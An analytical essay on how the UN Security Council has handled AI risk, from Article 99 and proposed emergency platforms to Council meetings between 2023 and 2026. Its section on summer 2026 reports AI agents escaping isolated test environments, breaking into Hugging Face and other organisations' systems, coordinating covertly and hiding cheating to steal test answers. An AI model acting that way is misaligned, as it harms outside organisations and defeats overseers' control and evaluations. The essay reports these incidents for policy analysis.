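Public proposals for UN action on advanced AI have focused mostly on the General Assembly and hardly mention Article 99. An open letter of March 2026 called for a special session of the Assembly on AGI, as reported in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the lawyer Jon Truby called for legal and diplomatic preparations in case an AI system escapes human control, including some idea of who would speak for humanity if governments had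 to negotiate with it.

Guterres's own proposal was more general and much more detailed. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" whenever a severe crisis spread across countries and sectors. He gave the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis as examples. The platform would have been a set of procedures, with no permanent organisation. His list of possible future shocks did not name AI, but it included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, events involving a biological agent, and unforeseen risks.

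António Guterres first suggested in 2021 that a big enough crisis should trigger the Emergency Platform automatically. His 2023 proposal still used the word "automatically" but left the decision to the Secretary-General, who would consider the severity, reach and complexity of the crisis and whether existing bodies could cope. Before deciding, he would consult the president of the General Assembly, the governments and agencies concerned, and "as appropriate" the president of the Security Council. The platform would then bring governments, international organisations, companies and experts together for a limited period and hold them to specific commitments. The UN would keep a list of specialists whom other bodies had already agreed to lend.

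In an AI crisis, the main appeal of the proposed emergency platform would have been its inclusion of companies and specialists, because the Council has no technical staff and its members are states. The platform would have supported the Council without taking over its powers, so it could not have ordered anyone to shut down an AI system. It was also designed to respond to shocks that had already disrupted many lives. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes such shocks as sudden catastrophes. Article 99 covers credible warnings of a coming catastrophe, but it is unclear whether such a warning would have been enough to activate the platform.

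Little of this survived in the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. In Action 54, they asked for ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The words "within existing authorities" exclude the new authority Guterres had wanted. Russia was still unhappy with the Pact as a whole and, according to the UN account of the meeting, proposed an amendment about non-intervention in states' domestic affairs and the duplication of work. The Assembly declined to consider the amendment.

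Follow-up has been modest. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page that tracks the commitment, lists an internal task team and a short paper, both completed by mid-2025, and consultations with governments planned for the end of that year. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, June 2026) measured progress on Action 54 through humanitarian and pandemic funding. Its entry on Action 54 does not mention an Emergency Platform. Total humanitarian funding had fallen by 26 per cent in a year, so a Secretary-General who convened a crisis group on AI would have a poorer organisation behind him. He can still convene one on his own initiative, as Guterres did in 2022 for food, energy and finance, and the Assembly welcomed that group afterwards.

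### When a state raises the alarm instead

Any member state can bring a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35, and Rule 3 then requires the president to call a meeting, just as it does under Article 99. The fifteen Council members have an easier route, because Rule 2 entitles each of them to a meeting on request. The Secretary-General's power to force a meeting on AI therefore matters only if none of the fifteen asks for one. This narrow case could arise if the elected members were afraid of offending Washington or Beijing.

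A state's referral has some advantages. Governments have intelligence services, and some can compel companies on their territory to hand over information. A state can also take the matter to the General Assembly under the same article, where no state has a veto. The main drawback is that other governments will ask what the referring state stands to gain. If China reported an accident at an American company, or the reverse, the meeting would probably turn into an argument about motives. The government of the country where the accident happened is best placed to report it, but also has the most to lose by doing so.

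A letter from the Secretary-General is useful because it does not come from a rival state. In 1960, when the Soviet delegate questioned the meeting on the Congo, Hammarskjöld insisted that he had called it on his own initiative and not on behalf of the Congolese government, although that government had asked the UN for help. A state that had lost control of an AI system, or discovered that a neighbour had, could similarly give the evidence privately to the Secretary-General, who would then write the letter.

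## Council meetings on AI from July 2023 to 2025

The Security Council met on AI five times between July 2023 and the end of 2025. Each meeting was held because one or more members wanted to discuss the subject, not in response to an emergency or an alert from the Secretary-General. A few speakers warned about loss of control, but most talked about weapons, disinformation and unequal access to AI.

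### How AI gets onto the Council's programme

The Council has no agenda item for AI and no schedule for reports on it. A member that wants a formal meeting on AI usually waits for its month as president, then schedules one under the broad agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". Each member's turn comes about every fifteen months, so an elected member gets one or two chances during its term. A member that cannot wait, or that expects resistance, can host an informal Arria-formula meeting.

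Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology from late 2016 to the end of 2025, starting with one on cybersecurity hosted by Spain and Senegal. Nearly two-thirds were informal Arria-formula meetings, partly because cybersecurity and related subjects are politically sensitive. A larger share of the AI meetings, three of five, were formal.

| Date | Format | Convener | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
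| 18 July 2023 | Briefing | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing | United States | AI and peace and security |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting | Greece, France and the Republic of Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for peace and security |
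| 24–25 September 2025 | Open debate | Republic of Korea | AI and international peace and security |

The timing of Council meetings on AI depends on which state holds the presidency that month and on that state's priorities. Seventeen months passed between the first formal meeting and the second. The presiding state also frames the question and picks the experts, so it has a lot of influence over whether loss of control comes up. The next president turns to its own priorities, and no one is required to follow up. But a small country can put AI before the Council during its month as president, even if a permanent member would prefer it didn't.

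### July 2023: the first meeting

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the first meeting. The group Security Council Report expected no outcome from it, and the group's forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that the United Kingdom planned to invite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The outside experts were instead Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

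Clark said companies had the computers, data and money to build the most powerful systems, but even they did not understand how those systems worked. He compared this to building engines without understanding combustion. A system might also show problems after its release that its developers had missed. No standards existed for testing frontier systems for safety or misuse, which left governments at a disadvantage in dealing with companies. He wanted governments to invest in testing before they attempted grand policies. This was useful advice, although his own company would be subject to the tests.

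Yi Zeng was much blunter, telling the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death are. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. He did not explain how exploiting human weaknesses would lead to extinction, so his near-term warning was poorly supported. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI to cover near-term and long-term dangers and help members make decisions.

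The official record, UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows that only three of the fifteen members clearly addressed control over AI itself. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and cited the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. He proposed negotiating a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Because a treaty takes years, that trigger is sensible for a slow-moving danger, but with a faster one there might be no time left to negotiate once the evidence was credible.

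China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse". He wanted governments to prevent risks beyond human control and ensure that people could always "press the pause button at critical moments". No other permanent member came as close that day to describing loss of control. Ecuador's ambassador raised alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and compared it with the questions nuclear-age physicists faced. He also called for a binding international framework.

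Almost all the other speakers talked about what people might do with AI. Nearly every member mentioned disinformation. France was worried about cyberattacks and information warfare, Ghana about autonomous weapons, and Gabon about terrorists and criminals. Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings about the future of civilisation but attributed them to "more alarmist" people. Several members also wanted to use AI in peacekeeping, for example to spot early signs of violence.

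Cleverly spoke about weapons of mass destruction, strategic stability and disinformation, but he did not raise loss of control either. He also announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit that autumn, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain had therefore introduced AI to the Council while planning to do its main work on safety elsewhere, with governments and companies it had invited.

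Members also disagreed about whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. Brazil's ambassador argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that it was too early to treat it mainly as a security matter. He asked the Council to stay ready for incidents but not to "overly securitize" AI, and thought the General Assembly was better suited to a long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the wider membership to develop the rules. Switzerland and Malta argued that the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI and anticipate threats from it. These positions are compatible, since the Assembly could make rules while the Council watched for emergencies. The meeting ended after just over two hours without any agreement.

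### December 2023 to April 2025

Albania and the United Arab Emirates held their Arria-formula meeting in the last weeks of their terms on the Council and limited it to hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. Council members already faced these problems, because false stories had turned local people against UN peacekeepers in several countries. The choice of subject left little room to discuss loss of control over AI.

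The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the second formal meeting, in December 2024. The outside experts were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. LeCun has often dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. He was as qualified as the professor who spoke in July 2023 and thought AI might cause extinction. It was reasonable for members to hear both views, but the two experts spoke at separate meetings and did not have to answer each other.

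On 24 December, five days after Blinken's meeting, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI drafted by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), member states affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report on the opportunities and risks. The Security Council did not adopt a text or ask for a report.

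Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored the April 2025 Arria-formula meeting, where members spent much of the time discussing how AI could help the Council. Most participating Council members wanted to continue working on AI, and several encouraged peacekeeping missions to use it for early warning and to counter false information. One member noted that the Council had at times told its committees to review new technologies periodically, and suggested that the whole Council do the same. Regular reviews would take little effort and would have made the Council's work on AI depend less on who held the presidency. Another member stressed sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other states' affairs. Security Council Report does not mention any discussion of loss of control at the meeting.

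### September 2025: the open debate

The Republic of Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third formal meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week. So many states asked to speak that the meeting continued the next day. Korea asked in its concept note, summarised in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), how states could use AI for peace and how the Council could help ensure its responsible use and strengthen existing initiatives. It also asked about the most immediate risks "posed by the misuse of AI", which left out risks from systems that nobody was misusing.

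Bengio warned about loss of control and also named the concentration of power as a risk. He told members that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to make AI reliably follow instructions. He said that because countries may not trust each other, an agreement would need technical means of checking that they keep their promises, as there are for nuclear weapons. The other outside expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, wanted smaller and cheaper systems that work in more languages, and public investment so that researchers outside a few rich companies could build them.

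Most Council members kept to familiar subjects on the first day, according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI made it easier to start wars and left less time for diplomacy, and cited his country's recent conflict with India. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Guyana's foreign minister said that AI was helping governments and armed groups to evade Council sanctions.

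President Lee warned about AI escaping human control, but he probably meant poor regulation more than a system acting on its own, because the results he feared were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which all involve people using AI against other people. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, agreed with Guterres that AI was an existential threat as well as a great opportunity. She asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. This was probably the most useful request by a Council member that day for addressing loss of control, because it would have given him a routine way to raise a concern without using Article 99.

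States outside the Council made some of the most specific proposals. According to the United Nations transcript of the second day, the foreign minister of Guatemala, which has no frontier AI companies, suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens peace and security. His three examples were recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better versions of themselves), autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves without human help), and assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction. The first two concern how people might lose control of AI, and nobody had brought the Council a more precise idea on that subject in the two years since its first meeting on AI.

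Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that an incident involving AI could lead states to misjudge each other and start a conflict, and that the Council might have to coordinate the response. That gives the Council a reason to act even if the incident was an accident. Belarus's foreign minister repeated his president's warning that AI able to teach itself could doom humankind if it got out of control. Morocco proposed an approach based on resolution 1540, in which the Council in 2004 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Because Morocco's proposal was about AI in the hands of such groups, it would help against misuse but do little about a system that escaped from a well-run company.

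### Where the permanent members stood

Russia objected to the venue from the start. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he did not see why the Council should host the discussion and called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He had asked an AI system whether AI was such a threat, and read out its answer. He told members that AI agreed with him, although the answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible dangers. He wanted a professional discussion first, which he expected to take years, and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

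Two years later Russia took AI risk more seriously. Its representative said that a race to outpace rivals with a poorly understood technology could pose an existential risk to humanity, like the arms race, but he still could not see how AI as a general theme fitted the Council's mandate. He also argued that Western states were overrepresented among the fifteen members and might use the Council to impose rules that suited them. Russia preferred bodies open to every state, such as the General Assembly's process on cyber threats and the expert group on autonomous weapons.

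Russia has a point about representation, and Brazil and Ghana had said something similar without the hostility to the West. Russia's list of alternatives is less convincing. The expert group covers weapons, and the cyber process covers the security of digital technology and how states use it, so neither was responsible for dealing with a general-purpose system that escapes its developer. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which Russia also welcomed, could at least discuss that risk, but neither could respond to an emergency.

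The United States changed its position most. Under President Biden in 2023, its representative welcomed further Council discussions, including on "when and how to take action" against governments or groups that misused AI. In September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. He did not object to the Council discussing AI, and he acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence. But he wanted countries to work through deals and diplomacy, and he promoted American AI exports.

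China supported a central role for the UN throughout, and by 2025 it called the Council's part in AI governance "indispensable". It also claimed some credit for bringing AI to the Council, because it had hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. It consistently demanded that AI stay under human control, though in 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, linked this mainly to autonomous weapons. In both speeches, China also complained about technological barriers and exclusive groups of countries, largely in criticism of American policy. In 2023 Zhang said that each country should be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. Neither he nor Ma offered to let outsiders inspect Chinese systems, so it is hard to tell how much China's support for human control would mean in a negotiation.

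Britain and France wanted the Council to stay involved, but proposed little for it to do about loss of control over AI. In 2025 the British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told members that superintelligence was on the horizon. He proposed to respond with resilience, meaning learning to use AI and building it safely into society, and with the research of Britain's AI Security Institute. France said the Council should add value within its mandate, through conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. It also wanted people to keep control over life-and-death decisions in war.

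At the end of 2025, a draft resolution on loss of control over AI would have faced possible vetoes from the United States and Russia. The United States was likely to reject its premise, while Russia could accept that AI was dangerous and still say that the Council was the wrong place to deal with it. Narrowing the text to particular threats might have eased Russia's objection, but the United States opposed international control of AI by any body.

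### The presidential statement and the joint statement

The Council agreed on one text about technology in this period, a presidential statement on scientific developments. Switzerland drafted it, and the Council adopted it on 21 October 2024, during the Swiss presidency. Council members, including Russia and the United States, agreed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, and that advances in different fields can combine to create both benefits and risks for peace. They also promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

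As of March 2026, Security Council Report still listed this statement as the only text the Council had adopted on technology as a subject in its own right. The permanent members agreed that science belonged in the Council's work, at least where it affected peace and security, but they did so partly because the statement was so general. It covers science as a whole and contains no procedure for dealing with a dangerous AI system. Switzerland and other members also tried and failed to get analytical reports on the subject from the Secretary-General. The Council had promised to be more systematic, but without reports or a schedule it still relied on individual members to raise the subject.

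The Council also adopted none of the more ambitious proposals, including Guatemala's red lines and Slovenia's proposal for regular briefings. In March 2026, nearly three years after Yi Zeng suggested a working group, Security Council Report was still recommending that members set up an informal group of experts on technology.

On 31 December 2025 four Council members issued a joint statement on AI. It carries less weight than the presidential statement, because four members cannot commit the other eleven. The Republic of Korea and Slovenia, two of the members most interested in AI, left the Council at the end of that day. Latvia joined the next day. Its foreign minister had promised at the September debate to continue the Republic of Korea's work and raise AI as an urgent issue of peace and security.

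## The September 2026 meeting on AI safety and what followed

Until the summer of 2026, the Council had discussed AI without an accident to respond to. Then AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called a meeting about the danger. Members heard detailed proposals and disagreed about who should act on them. The Council's later debates on technology that autumn were about maritime security and conflict resolution.

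### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-documented incident began on 9 July, eight days after the UN's scientific panel presented its preliminary report. OpenAI was evaluating its agents in an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, an essay published by Puel (2026), that the incident lasted until 13 July and that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the exercise OpenAI had given them.

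Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). That averages about one action every 25 seconds. The scientific panel published its own account as the General Assembly opened in September. The account described a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

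OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. According to Barrot, several versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. They too were supposed to have no internet access.

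On 23 September, the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The timing supported a point Barrot later made in his essay, that France knew only about the incidents reported to it and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

These incidents match only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, since neither company had asked them to attack anyone. But the July break-in was over within five days, and its apparent purpose was to cheat on a test. On Apollo Research's scale it looks like a "deviation", the lowest level. It still improved the Council's evidence. Earlier warnings about loss of control had to rely on forecasts and laboratory experiments, but speakers in September could point to a real victim with a log of the attack.

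### The briefing of 23 September

Barrot chaired the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Members heard from Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, and from three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, acts that he said "would be crimes if committed by a human". He named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. A year earlier he had asked the Council to plan for loss of control even if the probability was small. Now he said "the dangers are real and imminent", according to *AI leaders warn UN of security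 risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

"We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He thought companies should build a system only if they had strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. That is a demanding rule, and OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test two months earlier. He also said that accountable governments had to shape the most important decisions, which laboratories in San Francisco could not make alone.

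Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He was most worried about misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, and about capabilities growing faster than developers' ability to control them.

Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, was the least alarmed by powerful AI itself. He said the bigger danger was "asymmetry", where attackers have powerful AI but defenders don't, or only a few companies and countries have it. He also objected to science-fiction imagery and to language that treats AI systems as people, because he thought fear should not drive decisions about the technology. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

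The four speakers' requests overlapped a good deal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports most of the requests below, and Stanciuc reports the call for licensing.

| Request | Who made it |
|---|---|
| International reporting, notification or disclosure of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue |
| A common definition or classification of incidents | Bengio, Altman |
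| Common standards for testing frontier AI | Altman, Amodei |
| Ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify commitments | Amodei |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei |
| Secure channels for sharing news of threats and vulnerabilities | Altman |
| Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue |
| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio |
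| Licensing of frontier AI | Bengio |

Incident reporting, which all four wanted, would give the UN some of the information it now lacks about what happens inside AI companies. Deciding what a company must report is difficult. Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents significant to global security. It is unclear whether the July break-in would have qualified, because it hit a single company and the agents were after test answers. If the threshold is high, governments might hear nothing about the small accidents that come before a large one. Any reporting system would depend on the common definition that Bengio requested.

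The ban on AI-made biological weapons would probably be the easiest to agree on, and Amodei offered it as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. Nearly all states have already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A new agreement could still be useful if it required governments to make AI companies block work on such weapons. But it would address only misuse, not a system that escapes its developer.

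Licensing would go furthest. Altman's rule that companies need strong evidence of safety leaves open who judges the evidence, and without an outside authority each company would judge its own. A licensing authority could refuse permission. In the reported remarks, Altman and Amodei asked for common testing standards, as Anthropic's Jack Clark had in effect done in 2023, but neither asked for a licensing authority.

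To remedy the asymmetry, Delangue proposed greater use of open-source AI, which spreads capabilities more widely. This would help reduce the concentration of power, which Bengio also feared, but it makes loss of control harder to deal with. Once a company has published a model, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall every copy. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open-source AI, since Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. His proposal to make companies share full agent records is more useful for safety, because outside experts could check what an agent had done without relying on the developer's summary.

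### Marketing and the race between companies

Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A firm that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful. He answered that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

That answer is convincing for the incidents. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly another company's agents had penetrated its systems, and the Australian government had even less reason to promote OpenAI. The suspicion is stronger for the larger claims. A break-in to steal test answers does not show that AI could endanger all of humanity, and both chief executives had something to gain from the attention. Amodei spent part of his time describing a molecular discovery by Anthropic that he said might lead to a new way of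 editing genes. Common standards could also favour the largest companies, which can best afford to meet them. These motives do not make the warnings false, but they are a good reason to want outside testing.

Bengio said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their argument that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, attributing it to the companies' choices. He thought they were able to slow down, which they had said they would do if they could.

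He is right that no law obliges a company to train its next model as fast as possible. The companies would reply that if one of them slows down alone, its rivals carry on and the danger remains. This is a reasonable argument for rules that bind all competitors, but a poor excuse for doing nothing until such rules exist, because a company can better isolate its test environments without waiting for anyone.

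### Where states stood

The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it through a new global structure. In a statement published by the US mission and quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had reached the same conclusion in 2025, but the Council now had actual incidents to consider. A day before the meeting, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while it tried to win the race with China.

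China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted an early global framework with broad agreement. 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese news site's copy of a Xinhua report, gives the fullest summary of his speech. He asked countries to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with both AI's "inherent" risks and the risks from its use. Inherent risks could include loss of control, but he did not name it in the reported remarks. His call for better emergency response is notable because few speakers at earlier meetings had asked how countries would work together during an AI accident.

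Fu spent at least as much of the speech on access to technology. He defended each country's right to choose its own AI products, criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides, and encouraged open-source development, which many Chinese companies practise. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, set up on China's initiative, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China may therefore want the UN to lead in principle while a body in China does more of the practical work. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to inspections.

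Russia also wanted human control over AI, but it wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to the Chinese reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. "Intergovernmental" may have been a comment on the presence of three company heads. Requiring consensus would let any government block an agreement, giving every participant a power like the veto Russia already has in the Council.

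Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the Trump administration and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. That fairly describes the public mood at the UN that week but overstates the isolation inside the Council, because Russia also opposed letting an international body decide on AI controls, though it accepted the need for them. This difference between the US and Russia affects their speeches much more than it affects whether the Council could adopt a binding rule.

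Britain changed its emphasis most. In 2025 its representative had talked mainly about resilience and research. This time the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not prevent disaster alone. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, make companies more transparent and prepare better for accidents. But he planned to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, but most UN members have no seat, and its agreements are not legally binding. Britain had taken a similar approach in 2023, when it used the Council to draw attention to AI but negotiated at the Bletchley Park summit.

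France made the most far-reaching requests, with Barrot saying that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, and no other permanent member proposed anything like it at the meeting. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. France also argued that AI belonged before the Council because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

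Lewis G. Brown II, the ambassador of Liberia, one of the ten elected members, warned that hesitating today could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Even if all five permanent members agree, the Council needs at least four elected members to reach nine votes. If the United States and Russia refused to support a proposal to put AI on the agenda, six elected members would have to join China, France and Britain.

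### No agreed text

The Council does not appear to have adopted anything on 23 September. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) mentions a resolution or a statement. Even a presidential statement would have needed American consent, and a text that called for common rules would have contradicted Kratsios's speech.

Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not "in the driver's seat" on AI but that nobody had kicked it out of the car. Governments were setting some of the direction on AI in Washington, where Xi Jinping was arriving for talks with Trump and officials had discussed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents.

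In his essay of 30 October, Barrot defended the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". He said he had invited the company heads because the summer's accidents had happened despite promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to secure their models better.

His confidence about the future seems less justified. The United States had already reversed its position between 2023 and 2025, so government policy on this subject can go backwards. France will not hold the presidency again until around the end of 2027, and no decision from September requires the Council to return to the subject before then. Still, the meeting set a precedent for discussing an accident at a private company as a matter of international security, which another member could build on.

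### The rest of the Council's autumn

The September briefing was one of several Council sessions in late 2026 that dealt with AI or related technology.

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 11 September | Briefing | Counter-terrorism, including militants' use of AI and drones |
| 23 September | Briefing | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI |
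| 29 October | Open debate | New technology and maritime security |
| 18 November | First meeting of an informal expert group | Technology, peace and security |
| 24 November | Open debate | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change |

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report on the October debate, says the Council had met on AI seven times since July 2023. That total fits the five meetings held by the end of 2025, plus the dialogue on 2 September and the briefing three weeks later.

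The subject of the 2 September dialogue was probably less controversial than controlling AI. *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation policy paper that records the session, argues that permanent members will resist rules on the military AI they are developing but have less reason to oppose AI in mediation or peacekeeping. It recommends that the Council start with these areas, through recurring briefings and better use of its existing expert bodies. This is a sensible way to make the Council more familiar with AI, but a peacekeeping mission that uses AI to spot false rumours will not learn much about how to stop an agent that has left its test environment.

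Wording about technology caused trouble even on terrorism, an issue on which the permanent members have often worked together. The meeting on 11 September marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States, and members were due to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reports of tense negotiations over new language on technology and over which groups to name. Members all want to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, so they would presumably find it even harder to agree on a text about the safety of their own companies' systems.

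In October the Council turned to threats to shipping from cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks. Autonomous ships can malfunction, but shipping, unlike frontier AI, already has a specialised agency with rules and technical staff, the International Maritime Organization. Its first safety code for autonomous ships had taken effect in July.

Latvia, which had promised to keep AI before the Council, held the presidency in November, so it most likely organized the open debate on the 24th. Guterres asked there for common baselines and independent oversight of frontier AI. Much of the rest of the debate concerned technology in war. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that a push by about 100 countries to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had fallen short in Geneva the week before.

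Fu Cong told the Council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or make conflicts escalate. He again criticised technological barriers and rival blocs, and he opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other countries' affairs, as reported in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The report does not mention the risks inherent in AI systems, which he had raised in September. India, which is not a Council member, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. Its representative also said that AI analysis and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Nothing in either speech, as reported, responds to the Hugging Face break-in.

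### The new expert group

The Council's most practical step in 2026 was the first meeting of its informal expert group on technology, peace and security, on 18 November. Yi Zeng had suggested something similar more than three years earlier.

*Aware but Unwired* had warned that a dedicated subsidiary body would require more agreement among the permanent members than existed. An informal group avoids this problem because interested members can organise one without a formal Council decision. It also gives diplomats a place to discuss technology when the Council's president for the month has other priorities. That continuity could help with loss of control, because an ambassador who first hears about agents and test environments during an emergency will struggle to judge what a company says.

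Because the group is informal, it cannot demand information or commit the Council to anything. Its remit also covers technology in general, so it will have to divide its attention between frontier AI and drones, cyberattacks and disinformation, which members know better and see more often. The group could start by examining the July break-in, comparing Hugging Face's log, the scientific panel's account and OpenAI's own report.

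## Whether the UN has come to treat AI as a security threat

By the end of 2026, several speakers had told the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity, but the Council had adopted nothing in response. International relations researchers study this kind of gap under the term "securitization".

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a speaker with some standing names an existential threat to something people value, which they call the referent object. If an audience accepts the claim, measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or skipping the usual procedures, become legitimate.

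The speech by itself is a "securitizing move", which succeeds only when the targeted audience accepts it, according to E-International Relations, an academic website. For example, a president makes a securitizing move by calling migration a threat to the nation, and the move succeeds if parliament then votes him emergency powers.

An attempt to portray AI as a security threat can succeed even if the threat isn't real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that success shows only that the portrayal was persuasive. Securitization theory can therefore help explain how governments respond to warnings about loss of control, but it can't help judge how likely loss of control is.

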